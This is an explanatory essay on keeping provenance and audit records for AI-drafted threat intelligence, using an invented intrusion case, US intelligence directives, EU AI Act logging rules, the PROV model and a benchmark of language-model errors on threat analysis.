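# Provenance and audit records for AI-generated threat intelligence

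## Threat intelligence written by AI, and what a record of it is for

Threat intelligence is assessed information about attackers, their methods and their targets, which analysts produce for defenders to act on. Security companies, government agencies and the security teams of large organisations write it and share much of it with one another. AI systems now draft some of it. Provenance records and audit logs are kept so that, when an AI-drafted report turns out to rest on a bad source, somebody can establish what the system read, what it concluded, and which person approved the report's release.

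### What threat intelligence contains

A typical report lists indicators, which are technical traces of an attack such as a domain, an IP address or a file hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes). It also describes the attackers' techniques, from how they got in to how they carried data out. Finally, it gives an attribution, which is a claim about who was behind the attack, and the author's level of confidence, in words such as "likely" or "roughly even chance".

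IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* describes a recent example, the FBI's advisory of 13 November 2026 on ARTEX. ARTEX is an open-source platform, developed by a Chinese engineer, that uses a language model to test an organisation's defences. Attackers had been misusing it since at least August. According to the advisory, ARTEX automates reconnaissance, break-in and the preparation of stolen data for removal, and in some incidents the attackers went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The advisory also listed victims, including South Korean financial institutions from which attackers took the personal data of about 67,000 people.

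Attribution is harder. On 24 November the press reported a breach at the CIA and two other US agencies, in an unclassified system for analysing public material. According to Mint's *US spy agencies hit by cybersecurity breach*, which relays The New York Times, nobody has established who did it, but some early indications and the use of ARTEX suggest China. The article makes clear that confidence in this attribution is low. ARTEX has been openly available since July, so its author's nationality is poor evidence of who used it. The attribution therefore depends mostly on the early indications, which outsiders cannot inspect.

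Different readers use different parts of a report. A security engineer loads the indicators into tools that block them, while a response team searches its own network for the techniques. Ministers and company boards care more about the attribution, because it bears on whom to accuse and what the attacker may want next. All of them rely on work they did not do. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, writing under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand their "senses and sense-making" to a service to reduce uncertainty. They cannot repeat the work, so they depend on the stated confidence and, when somebody doubts it, on whatever supports it.

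Hedged claims may soon make up more of the threat intelligence that is shared. David Imbordino, who heads the Cybersecurity Directorate of the National Security Agency (NSA), said the agency was considering sharing more threat information with industry even when its confidence is not high, because AI is shortening the time attacks take. The Hindi-language Aaj Tak reported the remark in *CIA कर रही है 20 साल की सबसे बड़ी भर्ती*.

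A judgement here means a single analytic conclusion that could be wrong, such as "group G probably ran this intrusion". If a firewall's records show a certain domain, that is an observation, while the conclusion that group G controls the domain is a judgement. A single report can contain dozens of judgements that rest on different evidence, and one can be wrong while others are right, so it is better to keep a record for each judgement than for each report.

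### How an agent writes a report

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, which let it search, read and write over many steps. Its work on a threat report divides roughly into five parts.

1. **Collect.** The agent searches public reporting, commercial data feeds and internal files, and picks what to open. A document that it skipped has no influence on the result, and nobody who reads the finished report will notice the gap.
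2. **Read.** Software places the chosen text in the prompt, which is everything the model was given to read for one response: standing instructions, task, retrieved documents and tool results. A long document may enter only in part.
3. **Extract.** The model pulls out indicators, dates, techniques and the names of groups.
4. **Judge.** It compares these with what its sources contain about known attackers, and settles on a conclusion and a word for its confidence. It also draws on what it absorbed in training, for which it can usually give no source.
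5. **Draft.** It writes the prose and attaches citations.

The divisions are less clear in practice. A model may extract, judge and draft in one response, leaving no intermediate output unless the designers made the agent write one. Mistakes can also carry over, so if the agent misreads a date while extracting, the error can reappear two steps later as a confident sentence about timing that cites a real document.

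Practitioners disagree about how many of these steps to hand over to AI. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an essay by people building an intelligence team around AI, assigns high-volume triage and flagging to the system. Analysts accept or challenge what it flags, or add context it lacks, and people still make the judgements. By some accounts, the CIA has already gone further.

### The CIA's AI-generated report

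On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told a Washington audience that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). It is unclear how much people contributed to the report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as "written without human involvement". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary by the event's host, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a technology and national security nonprofit, calls it "AI-assisted".

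An AI-assisted report may have a human author who used a model for some paragraphs, whereas a fully autonomous one is written from its sources by a model with no person involved. The host's summary and the press coverage differ on which kind this was, so "without human involvement" is best treated as unconfirmed.

None of these accounts gives the report's subject, the model, the sources, any checks or how the report was used, so we can't assume it dealt with cyber threats. *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026), an attendee's write-up, places the report in the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs human sources, but the other accounts do not confirm this. If it is right, the report may have been closer to a write-up of collected information than to an analyst's assessment, and the model may have made fewer judgments.

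The CIA may not have been the first agency to do this. Freedberg (2025) reported in Breaking Defense that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, already put a standard border around its AI-generated products with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Its director said that "no human hands" took part in that template or its dissemination. The label provides minimal provenance, since it shows that a machine made the product but not which machine, from what material, or under whose authority.

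Ellis said the CIA will build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within about two years, and he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The co-workers will not do analysts' thinking for them, he said, but will "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards", as quoted by Defense One. But drafting a key judgement does some of that thinking, because the drafter chooses the first conclusion and the first confidence word, and the analyst edits from there.

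The government's push to adopt AI has continued since. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that a national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered US intelligence agencies to buy AI faster, and that the NSA plans a reorganisation with a mission centre for AI, due to be fully working in January 2027. The CIA's director set out his agency's reorganisation on 30 June. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), he promised to "take smart risks" with AI and insisted that "only people can decide which path to follow", but did not mention the AI-generated report.

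A separate essay in The Cipher Brief attributes to Ellis four questions that the agency has yet to settle: how to source and validate AI-assisted analysis, how much confidence to attach to it, how to tell a machine's synthesis from a person's judgement, and what standards should govern AI-generated content in finished intelligence. The public accounts of the CIA's own report leave the third question open because they don't identify which parts, if any, a person wrote.

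### An invented case

The following case is invented, and it is deliberately ordinary.

An intrusion cluster is a set of break-ins that analysts group by shared traces, often before anyone can say who was behind them. An organisation asks an AI agent to assess one such cluster, C-17. The agent reads two public reports and one internal incident file, and writes that C-17 is "likely" the work of group G. Analyst A reviews the draft and lowers this to "roughly even chance". Manager B approves the lowered version, and the organisation shares it with six partners. Six weeks later, the publisher of one of the public reports withdraws it.

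Nobody here has misbehaved. A's edit was cautious, but "roughly even chance" is still a strong claim about one named group when dozens of others could have done it. The claim needs evidence, and some of that evidence may just have been lost.

### Provenance, log, explanation and truth

Four things are easily run together when people ask for AI-written intelligence to be "traceable" or "explainable".

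Provenance is a record of what a judgement was derived from, what process produced it and who is responsible for it. For C-17, it would show that the judgement derives from two public reports and an incident file, that the agent drafted it, that A changed the confidence and that B approved the result. In the design that The Cipher Brief sets out, the system attaches a note to every item it collects, recording where the item came from, which automated step found it and what analysts then decided about it, so whoever receives a judgement also receives its basis. A partner who holds the provenance of the C-17 judgement can find the withdrawn report among its sources without waiting for a telephone call.

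An audit log is the time-ordered list of events (created, edited, reviewed, approved, withdrawn) that an investigator can use to check that account. For example, the statement that B approved "roughly even chance" is false if the log shows B's approval before A's edit, because the wording B approved was "likely". Without a log, provenance has to be taken on trust. But a log also creates a security risk, because a full list of what an organisation's analysts and agents searched for and read would be valuable to an attacker. Security specialists quoted by IBTimes UK made this point about the CIA's system after the November breach, saying that the material in it was public but the pattern of analysts' interest in it was not.

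An explanation is a set of reasons offered for a judgement. For example, the agent might write that C-17 is likely the work of group G because both use the same malware and register domains in the same way. This is useful to A, who can check each reason against the incident file, but it is poor evidence of how the model reached its judgement. The Cipher Brief essay argues that judgement should be left to people because nobody can rely on a model's account of its own reasoning as a faithful record of why it reached a conclusion. The essay does not test this claim, and it concedes that human analysts have also formed much of their judgement by reflex and recorded it badly. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that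 generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses.

Evidence that a judgement is true has to come from the world. If the police seized a server that group G controls and found the files stolen in the C-17 break-ins, that would be evidence about whether G did it, but even carefully kept records of the agent's sources, A's edit and B's approval would not be.

A complete record can describe a false judgement. Suppose another group ran C-17 and copied G's tools to mislead investigators. The agent was then wrong about G, but every entry in the record may still be correct, because the agent did read those three documents and did write "likely". Conversely, an analyst sometimes guesses right and keeps no notes.

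A record does allow a judgement to be scored, provided that nobody revises it afterwards. The Cipher Brief essay proposes the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim was true, 0 if it was false). Lower is better. If "likely" stands for 70 per cent, the agent scores 0.09 if G was responsible and 0.49 if not. A's even chance scores 0.25 either way. One case settles very little, but the average over several hundred would show whether A's corrections improve on the agent's drafts. The essay claims only that recording makes analysts' accuracy measurable, not that it makes them more accurate. Even that may be too strong for attribution, because the essay is mainly concerned with forecasts, whose outcomes usually become known, whereas the question of who ran an intrusion may never be settled. The essay also acknowledges that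 the method has yet to be demonstrated over a long track record.

### What an investigator would ask

The withdrawal of the public report does not by itself make the C-17 judgement wrong. It means that somebody has to look again, and that person would want to know:

- Why did the publisher withdraw the report? One mistaken indicator is a different matter from a mistaken attribution to group G.
- Which text of it did the agent read? The publisher may have edited the page before withdrawing it.
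- Does the other public report have evidence of its own, or does it repeat the withdrawn one? If it repeats it, the agent had two independent sources where it appeared to have three.
- Which model snapshot wrote "likely"? (A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, as opposed to a name that the provider can point to a different version.) What else was in its prompt?
- Why did A lower the confidence? If A already distrusted the report that has now gone, lowering the figure again would count the same doubt twice.
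- What did B look at before approving: the sources, A's change, or only the final wording?
- Has anyone altered these entries in the past six weeks, and would it show?
- What wording did each of the six partners receive, what have they done because of it, and who will tell them?
- With the withdrawn report set aside, does the remaining evidence still support "roughly even chance"?

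## What intelligence directives and AI law require to be recorded

Whether an investigator could answer those questions about C-17 depends partly on what the organisation had to record. If it were a US intelligence agency, most of its duties would come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, or "intelligence community". ODNI issues Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs) and more detailed Intelligence Community Standards (ICSs). ICD 203 governs how analysts express judgements, and ICD 206 governs how they cite sources. ICS 206-01 extends the citation rules to public material and AI tools, and ICD 505 covers how agencies manage AI. In Europe, the EU AI Act's logging requirements are the nearest equivalent, but they cover very few of the systems that write threat intelligence.

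### ICD 203 and the words for probability

ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (January 2015), requires an analyst who expresses a likelihood to use one of two sets of terms, with each term tied to a range of percentages.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
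| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, analyst A's edit to the C-17 report lowered the judgement by one step. The size of the change is unclear, because the agent's "likely" could have meant anything from 55 to 80 per cent. If group G was responsible, the agent's Brier score is 0.04 at 80 per cent and about 0.20 at 55 per cent. ICD 203 requires only the word, so an agency that wants to score its analysts later has to record the number as well.

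The directive also separates likelihood, which is how probable a claim is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for it is. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. ICD 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them. When the public report behind C-17 disappears, A might reasonably keep "roughly even chance" but lower the confidence from moderate to low. A record with only one field for both could not show that change.

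Other standards in ICD 203 require analysts to distinguish evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives (here, another group that copied G's tools) and state how a major judgement differs from earlier published ones. These standards all apply to the finished product. ICD 203 does not require an agency to keep the agent's original "likely", so a fully compliant report could leave no trace that A changed anything.

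The ICD 203 likelihood scale is optional outside government. *ICD 203 Analytic Standards* (2026), a page of research notes, uses it to show what journalism lacks. Private security firms can also decide for themselves what "likely" means.

### ICD 206 and the sources behind a judgement

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or ICD 206, comes closest to requiring a record for each judgement. Analysts must add a numbered citation whenever the text names a source, and whenever a specific judgement, alternative hypothesis or confidence level depends on one. Each citation must give the originator, title, date, page (if there is one) and an identifier precise enough for a reader to retrieve the source. It also carries classification markings and, unless the main text already has one, a short description of the source's quality.

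For C-17, that means citing the two public reports and the incident file. Analysts should also cite the most original usable source. If the second public report merely repeats the first, they should cite the first so that readers do not count the same evidence twice, but this depends on someone noticing the repetition. ODNI strongly encourages, but does not require, a summary of which sources corroborate one another and which conflict.

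The directive is much less useful for establishing what an agent read. Citations cover the sources the analysis depends on. Analysts may list background reading separately, but not merely to show how widely they searched, and ODNI warns against exhaustive source lists, which is sensible for readers. However, if the C-17 agent had opened forty other documents and set them aside, including one that pointed to a different group, the finished report could comply with ICD 206 without mentioning any of them. Only a separate log of the agent's activity would show that it had opened them.

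An agency must keep a record of a source for at least one year if the source is changeable, such as a web page, or short-lived, such as a phone conversation, or if agency policy does not provide for storing it systematically. If a product's judgements hold for a stated period, the agency must keep the record for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. An investigator looking into C-17 after six weeks should find the withdrawn report as the agency captured it. After fourteen months, there might be no captured copy left to compare. The agency's own report would probably survive, since agencies often keep their products permanently, as MeriTalk noted in its coverage of ICS 206-01.

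Readers do not always see a product's sources. ICD 206 applies only to the types of product that agencies designate for it. Analysts may alter or remove citations in versions with a lower classification, and they remove them before public release. So the six partners who received the C-17 judgement might be unable to tell that it relied on the withdrawn report. In a crisis, an agency can publish first and reissue the product with its sources within 30 days. This could easily happen during a fast-moving intrusion.

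### ICS 206-01 and how to cite an AI tool

ODNI signed ICS 206-01 on 2 December 2024. According to Federal News Network, it replaced an unpublished 2017 standard and applies across the intelligence community, including to analysis that combines public and secret sources. Pangea Research says the older version did not mention AI, and its guide describes the new standard as treating an AI tool like any other source. An analyst who relies on an informant describes the informant's access and reliability, and should give the reader similar information about a model.

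The most specific public breakdown of the AI fields is a checklist by Zubic, in *ICS 206–01*, which paraphrases the standard. It contains four items:

- the name of the tool or system
- performance metrics, such as precision and recall
- the origin of the training data
- the model version and relevant parameters.

The standard's own example citation for generative AI is less detailed. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason's post on the blog of the data vendor Babel Street, reproduces the example, which names an invented platform and gives the full prompt, a request for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. It omits the model version and date. An analyst who followed the example instead of the longer list would leave an investigator unable to tell which model snapshot produced the output.

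Neither version fits an agent very well. Precision is the share of a tool's positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. Both suit a classifier that labels files as malicious or harmless. An agent that attributes intrusions has no such figures unless somebody has tested it on cases with known answers, and few attribution cases have them. The prompt is also a problem, because the Beijing example is a few typed sentences, whereas the prompts behind C-17 included two reports and an incident file and changed with every step. Quoting only the task a person typed would omit nearly everything the model read.

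### ICD 505 and the management of AI

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, regulates AI systems more than the reports written with their help. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025. ODNI later made technical amendments to reflect President Trump's executive orders on diversity programmes and related matters. The directive covers AI that agencies develop, acquire or use, or that others use on their behalf.

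Clause D.4.c requires agencies to make their AI auditable for performance and for compliance with guidance, to audit it periodically, and to let staff verify the results. The audit covers the system as a whole, so an auditor could find that the agent tends to overstate attributions without opening the record of C-17.

The next clause, D.4.d, requires agencies to track "AI provenance" throughout a system's life and to enter each model in a central registry. The community's chief AI officer decides what a registry entry contains. ICD 505 does not define AI provenance, but the phrase seems to mean the history of the model, since the registry is the main means of tracking it. That history is only one part of the provenance of a judgement. The directive does not require individual reports to refer to the registry, so an agency could register its models properly and still be unable to tell which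 one wrote the word "likely" in a report.

Under D.6.a, staff "remain responsible and accountable" for analysis derived from AI, and a related provision requires that they be able to challenge and reject its output. An agency therefore can't blame the agent for C-17. D.6.a does not require a named individual for each judgement. But D.4.b requires a process for identifying accountability when AI output is inaccurate, and that process seems unworkable unless the record names A and B.

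Agencies must also tell recipients when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive, for example with a watermark (D.6.b). They may withhold the notice for operational or security reasons or to protect sources and methods. The C-17 report clearly counts as AI-produced, since the agent drafted it and A changed one phrase. The rule is harder to apply when an agent only picks which documents a human analyst will read, because its selection may well determine the conclusion even though the analyst writes every word. ICD 505 does not define "substantially", so two agencies could label the same work differently.

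Finally, D.7.b requires traceability of data across AI inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Some qualification like this is unavoidable, because nobody can reliably trace a sentence back to all the training data that influenced it. Software can, however, store the text of documents placed in a prompt as the agent runs. The clause doesn't distinguish between training data and prompt documents, or specify who decides what is practicable. An agency that found long prompts expensive to store could invoke the same qualification.

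### The exemption for free public AI

Only the risk management clause of ICD 505 applies to AI that meets four conditions: it is generally available to the public without charge, the agency uses it on the same terms as everyone else, no agency has modified it, and its use complies with law and policy. An analyst who pasted the two public C-17 reports into a free chatbot would have no duty under ICD 505 to register the model, preserve traceability or notify recipients. If the answer then supported a judgement in a covered product, the analyst would still have to cite the tool under ICS 206-01, and that citation may be the only record of AI use that the rules require.

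ICD 505 does not address agents that an agency builds around a free, downloaded model, but its exemption probably does not cover them. The directive defines AI as a machine-based system, and here that system is the agency's own combination of model, tools and instructions, which the public cannot use. On a narrow reading, the agent would be exempt because its model is unmodified. Interim Intelligence Community guidance on foundation models distinguishes fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), from connecting the model to data and tools, which does not change them.

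### Whether the directives are still in force

All four documents appear to be in force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* marks directives that ODNI has withdrawn, and none of the four is marked. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* also lists all four, under a notice that the community's policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction". But ODNI no longer updates the archived copy of its list, so that copy would not show a recent withdrawal.

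ICD 505 is the least secure. Its impact assessments and minimum rules on risk rely on National Security Memorandum-25, issued in October 2024. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 rescinded and replaced that memorandum and its associated guidance. ICD 505's clauses on audits, registration, notice and traceability don't depend on the rescinded memorandum, so as worded they still bind agencies. A section of the U.S. Code separately provides for rules on how to audit the intelligence community's models and what documentation auditors should receive, and a presidential memorandum cannot repeal a statute. Even so, ICD 505 seems likely to be revised. In March 2026 ODNI was still developing its policy framework and standards for adopting AI, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Claims Progress in Largest-Ever IC Tech Modernization*.

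### The EU AI Act

The logging duties in the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A firm that builds and uses its own agent can be both provider and deployer.

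An agent that drafts threat intelligence for a private firm will rarely count as high-risk under the Act. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, migration and policing, but not threat intelligence. The closest entry is AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, including digital infrastructure and the supply of electricity or water. However, the Act's recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. An electricity company could therefore use the agent to investigate C-17 without triggering the logging duties. That could change if the same system also controlled equipment that protects people from physical harm.

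Police work is the more realistic exception. Annex III includes some systems that law enforcement authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess the reliability of evidence or to profile people during criminal investigations. If a cybercrime unit used the agent to decide whether server records were reliable evidence against a suspect, the agent could well be high-risk. Its provider might claim the Act's exemption for systems that perform only a preparatory task and pose no significant risk, but that exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals.

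Intelligence services are mostly outside the Act. It does not apply to systems that organisations use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and private contractors can benefit from this exclusion as well as state agencies. Because the use must be exclusive, a company that supplied the C-17 agent to both an intelligence service and the police could not rely on the exclusion for the police work.

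Even where these duties apply, an investigator could answer only some questions from the required logs. Article 12 sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as the times of use and the people who verified a match. For other systems, it describes the purposes the logs must serve, but does not specifically require the full prompt or a reviewer's reason for changing a probability. The six-month minimum retention period is also short. If the publisher had withdrawn its report after seven months, the organisation might already have lawfully deleted the logs, unless another law required it to keep them longer. Data-protection law, by contrast, can require it to delete personal data.

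The duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to Annex III uses and the second to AI built into regulated products.

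### Private security firms

A private security firm that writes the C-17 report with its own agent and sells it to banks has none of the recording duties described above, because the US directives bind intelligence agencies and the firm's agent is not high-risk under the EU Act. Neither requires the firm to keep the prompt, identify the model, name the reviewer or preserve a copy of the withdrawn report. Its customer contracts may still require some of these records, or it may keep them because it expects a dispute.

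When the firm works for an agency, ICD 505 covers the AI it uses on the intelligence community's behalf, so the agency would need contract terms that let it meet its own duties. An agency that only cites the firm's report is in a weaker position. Pangea Research explains that, when a data provider is not the original source, ICS 206-01 calls for the citation to include who created the original data, where it is hosted and any changes made to it. The analyst can ask the firm for these details, but the standard does not oblige the firm to supply them.

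The duties that do exist translate into record fields roughly as follows.

| Duty | Whom it binds | Record field that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Express likelihood in standard terms (ICD 203) | US intelligence agencies | Likelihood term, with confidence in a separate field |
| Cite the source on which a judgement depends (ICD 206) | US agencies, for covered products | Source identifier, originator, title and date, linked to the judgement |
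| Keep a record of changeable sources for at least a year (ICD 206) | US agencies, for covered products | Stored copy, capture date and earliest deletion date |
| Cite AI tools (ICS 206-01) | US agencies, for products within the standard | System name, model version, parameters, performance, training-data origin and prompt |
| Register each model and track its provenance (ICD 505) | US agencies, except for exempt free AI | Registry entry for the model |
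| Identify accountability for inaccurate output (ICD 505) | US agencies, except for exempt free AI | Names of the reviewer and approver |
| Inform recipients of AI's part in the data (ICD 505) | US agencies, unless security, operations or source protection prevents it | AI label and list of recipients |
| Keep inputs and outputs traceable where practicable (ICD 505) | US agencies, except for exempt free AI | Links from stored inputs to the model's response and the judgement |
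| Log events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months (EU AI Act) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 for Annex III uses | Timestamped event log with a retention date |

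## What the record of one judgement contains

The directives name some of the fields a record needs but do not specify its layout. Three published schemas supply parts of a layout: PROV (a general model of provenance), GCVE's labels for AI-assisted vulnerability data, and STIX (the common format for exchanging threat intelligence). None fully covers a judgement that an AI agent drafted and a person changed, so an organisation has to combine them and add its own fields.

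### Why each judgement needs its own record

Suppose the C-17 report contains thirty judgements and cites twenty sources. A single record for the report would list all twenty sources together, so if a publisher withdrew one, somebody would have to reread all thirty judgements to find those that relied on it. If each judgement had its own record, they could find those judgements by searching the records for the withdrawn source.

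Review causes a similar problem. A may have checked the attribution to group G against the incident file but only skimmed the section on techniques. If the organisation marks the whole report "reviewed", readers will assume that A gave both the same attention.

Thirty records would be a burden to fill in by hand, but people mainly have to enter their own changes and the reasons for them. One run of the agent usually produces the whole draft, so software can store the model and other details of the run once and link every record to them. The agent can supply each judgement's sources and likelihood as it writes.

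Deciding where one judgement ends and the next begins is harder. "C-17 is likely the work of group G, which wants customer data" contains two judgements, because G could have run the break-ins for some other purpose. A workable test is whether one part could be false while the other is true. Applied strictly, this test would split nearly every sentence, so there also has to be a lower limit. An observation needs a source but not its own record.

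Judgements also build on one another. If the report concludes that G has started to attack a new industry, that conclusion depends on the C-17 attribution, and its record should list the C-17 record as a source. Otherwise, a search for conclusions that depend on the withdrawn report would miss this one. The report as a whole also needs a short record, because B approved it and the partners received it as one document.

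### The PROV model

*PROV-DM* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes provenance in terms of the entities, activities and people involved in producing something. The model is not limited to web pages. For example, astronomers use the same relations in a provenance model from the International Virtual Observatory Alliance (IVOA, 2019).

The documentation of prov, a Python library for the model, quotes W3C's definitions of its three building blocks:

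- An entity is a thing "with some fixed aspects", such as a document or a dataset.
- An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities. Editing a document is an activity.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

PROV's term "agent" therefore covers more than AI agents. In the C-17 case, it covers the AI agent, analyst A and manager B.

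Relations connect the blocks, and most of them point from a result to its origin. In the table below, P1 and P2 are stored copies of the two public reports, and F is the incident file. J1 is the AI agent's draft judgement ("likely"), and J2 is A's version ("roughly even chance").

| PROV relation | What it connects | In the C-17 case |
|---|---|---|
| `used` | An activity to an entity it drew on | The drafting run used P1, P2 and F. A's review used J1, and B's approval used J2. |
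| `wasGeneratedBy` | An entity to the activity that produced it | The drafting run produced J1. A's review produced J2. |
| `wasDerivedFrom` | An entity to an earlier entity | J1 derives from P1, P2 and F. J2 derives from J1. |
| `wasAttributedTo` | An entity to the agent responsible for it | The AI agent is responsible for J1, and A for J2. |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | An activity to the agent responsible for it | The AI agent carried out the drafting run, A the review and B the approval. |

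Even this small diagram shows details that a sentence of prose would blur. J1 and J2 are separate entities, so the record keeps the agent's "likely" after A's edit. B's approval used J2 without producing a new version, so nobody can later mistake B for the author of the wording. P1 is a stored copy rather than a web address because a publisher can edit or withdraw a web page, which therefore lacks the fixed aspects that matter here.

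For an AI agent, software can log `used` automatically because it places each document in the prompt. A `wasDerivedFrom` entry is a claim that a document affected the result, and the evidence for it is usually the agent's own citation or a reviewer's reading. A document that the agent opened and ignored would therefore appear under `used` but not under `wasDerivedFrom`.

PROV also allows software to be responsible. That helps with tracing but complicates accountability, because ICD 505 makes staff responsible for analysis derived from AI. Under W3C's definition, one agent can be responsible for another's activity, so the record can show that the AI agent produced J1 and that the organisation, or a named person in it, is responsible for the agent's work.

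PROV defines general terms for describing provenance rather than a fixed set of fields to fill in. It provides no field for a likelihood or for A's reasons, and its core relations don't distinguish a source that supports a judgement from one that contradicts it. If P2 had argued that G was not involved, and the agent had considered and rejected that argument, the diagram could look the same.

### Linking each claim to a passage

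P1 may be forty pages long. If the record links J1 to the whole of P1, the reviewer has to find the relevant sentence, and without it can easily miss the mistakes that language models make with technical details.

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of such mistakes. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built a benchmark from the daily work of a corporate threat intelligence team and tested four models on it: GPT-4o, o3-mini, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best.

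| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which articles deserve analysis | 488 articles | Recall 0.91–1.00, precision 0.27–0.40 |
| Give accepted articles a priority | Articles from the same set | 55–60% matched the analysts' score |
| Find more pages about an incident | 55 starting articles | 0.2–3.5 useful new pages per incident |
| Extract indicators | 1,310 indicators | Precision 0.69–0.88 |
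| Identify attack techniques | 1,565 techniques | Precision 0.18–0.35, recall 0.14–0.23 |
| Describe the attacker | 412 articles | Accuracy 1.5–3.7 out of 5 |
| Explain the root cause | 412 articles | Accuracy 3.5–4.6 out of 5 |

The models were much better at copying indicators out of a text than at naming the techniques it described. They were also better at explaining how an attack worked than at describing who was behind it, which matters most for C-17.

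Security experts at the company supplied the correct answers for the articles, indicators and techniques. GPT-4o graded the written descriptions, using criteria that senior experts had helped to draft. After two rounds of adjustment on about 100 articles, its grades agreed with the experts' more than 95 per cent of the time. That figure comes from the same process that was used to tune the grader, so it may be somewhat too high. The tested models are also old, and current ones probably make fewer errors, so the types of error are more useful here than the rates.

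Graders scored descriptions of attackers partly on whether the text linked its information to the original article. The models scored between 1.1 and 3.0 out of 5 on this criterion. Descriptions from the highest-scoring model, o3-mini, were still hard to check, although they scored 4.8 for clarity.

#### A commit identifier and a wrong technique name

In one example, a model found a string beginning "96ad4e" in an article and reported it as the SHA-1 hash of a malicious file. It was a commit identifier, which labels a saved version of source code. The two often have the same format because the version-control program Git has traditionally computed its identifiers with SHA-1 too, so software that checks only the format would accept the string. A defender who loaded it into a blocking tool would be searching for a file that doesn't exist.

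If the record had linked the indicator to the sentence it came from, a reviewer would probably have noticed within seconds that the sentence was about source code.

In the other example, a model labelled some attacker behaviour "T1556.004: Bypass User Account Control". The number comes from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques that the non-profit MITRE maintains, and refers to tampering with how network devices such as routers check passwords. User Account Control, however, is a security prompt in Windows. A program that reads the number and a person who reads the name would understand the attack differently.

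The reviewer can see that the label is inconsistent by looking up the number in the catalogue. To find out which half is wrong, the reviewer has to read the source's description of what the attackers did.

#### What a useful pointer contains

A pointer to a passage needs the hash of the stored copy, the exact words, and their position in the text. A page number is often too coarse, and most web pages have none. If the record includes the exact words, software can easily check that they occur in the stored copy, which catches invented quotations. It can't confirm that the words support the claim, so a person still has to read them.

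A written justification is not enough on its own. Chen and colleagues also built the Threat Research Agent, which drafts reports for their analysts and gives a confidence level and a short justification for each technique. Its draft about a network of hijacked MikroTik routers, which the researchers present as a success, lists "Spearphishing Link" among eight techniques. The justification refers to emails with fake freight invoices, but the same draft states that the emails contained a zip file, which suggests ATT&CK's separate technique for malicious attachments. Because the justification paraphrases the source, a reviewer would have to search several articles to find out whether any email contained a link.

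The system also checks indicators against VirusTotal, a service that collects scan results for files and web addresses. In a draft about attacks on Ivanti's remote-access products, it marked one of four file hashes as verified and the other three as missing from VirusTotal's database. Recording this is sensible because a missing hash isn't necessarily wrong, and new malware may not have reached the database yet. The checks helped only modestly. The paper's detailed results show that the system improved the precision of indicators by about 2 to 5 percentage points, although its text claims 26.

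For C-17, the agent gave two reasons for naming group G: the malware and the way the attackers registered domains. Each reason needs at least two pointers, one to evidence of what happened in C-17 and one to evidence that G does the same. The malware pointers lead to section 4 of the incident file and paragraph 6 of P1, and the domain pointers lead to section 5 of the incident file and paragraph 3 of P2. If P1's publisher later withdraws it, an investigator can see immediately that the malware reason no longer has evidence that G uses this malware.

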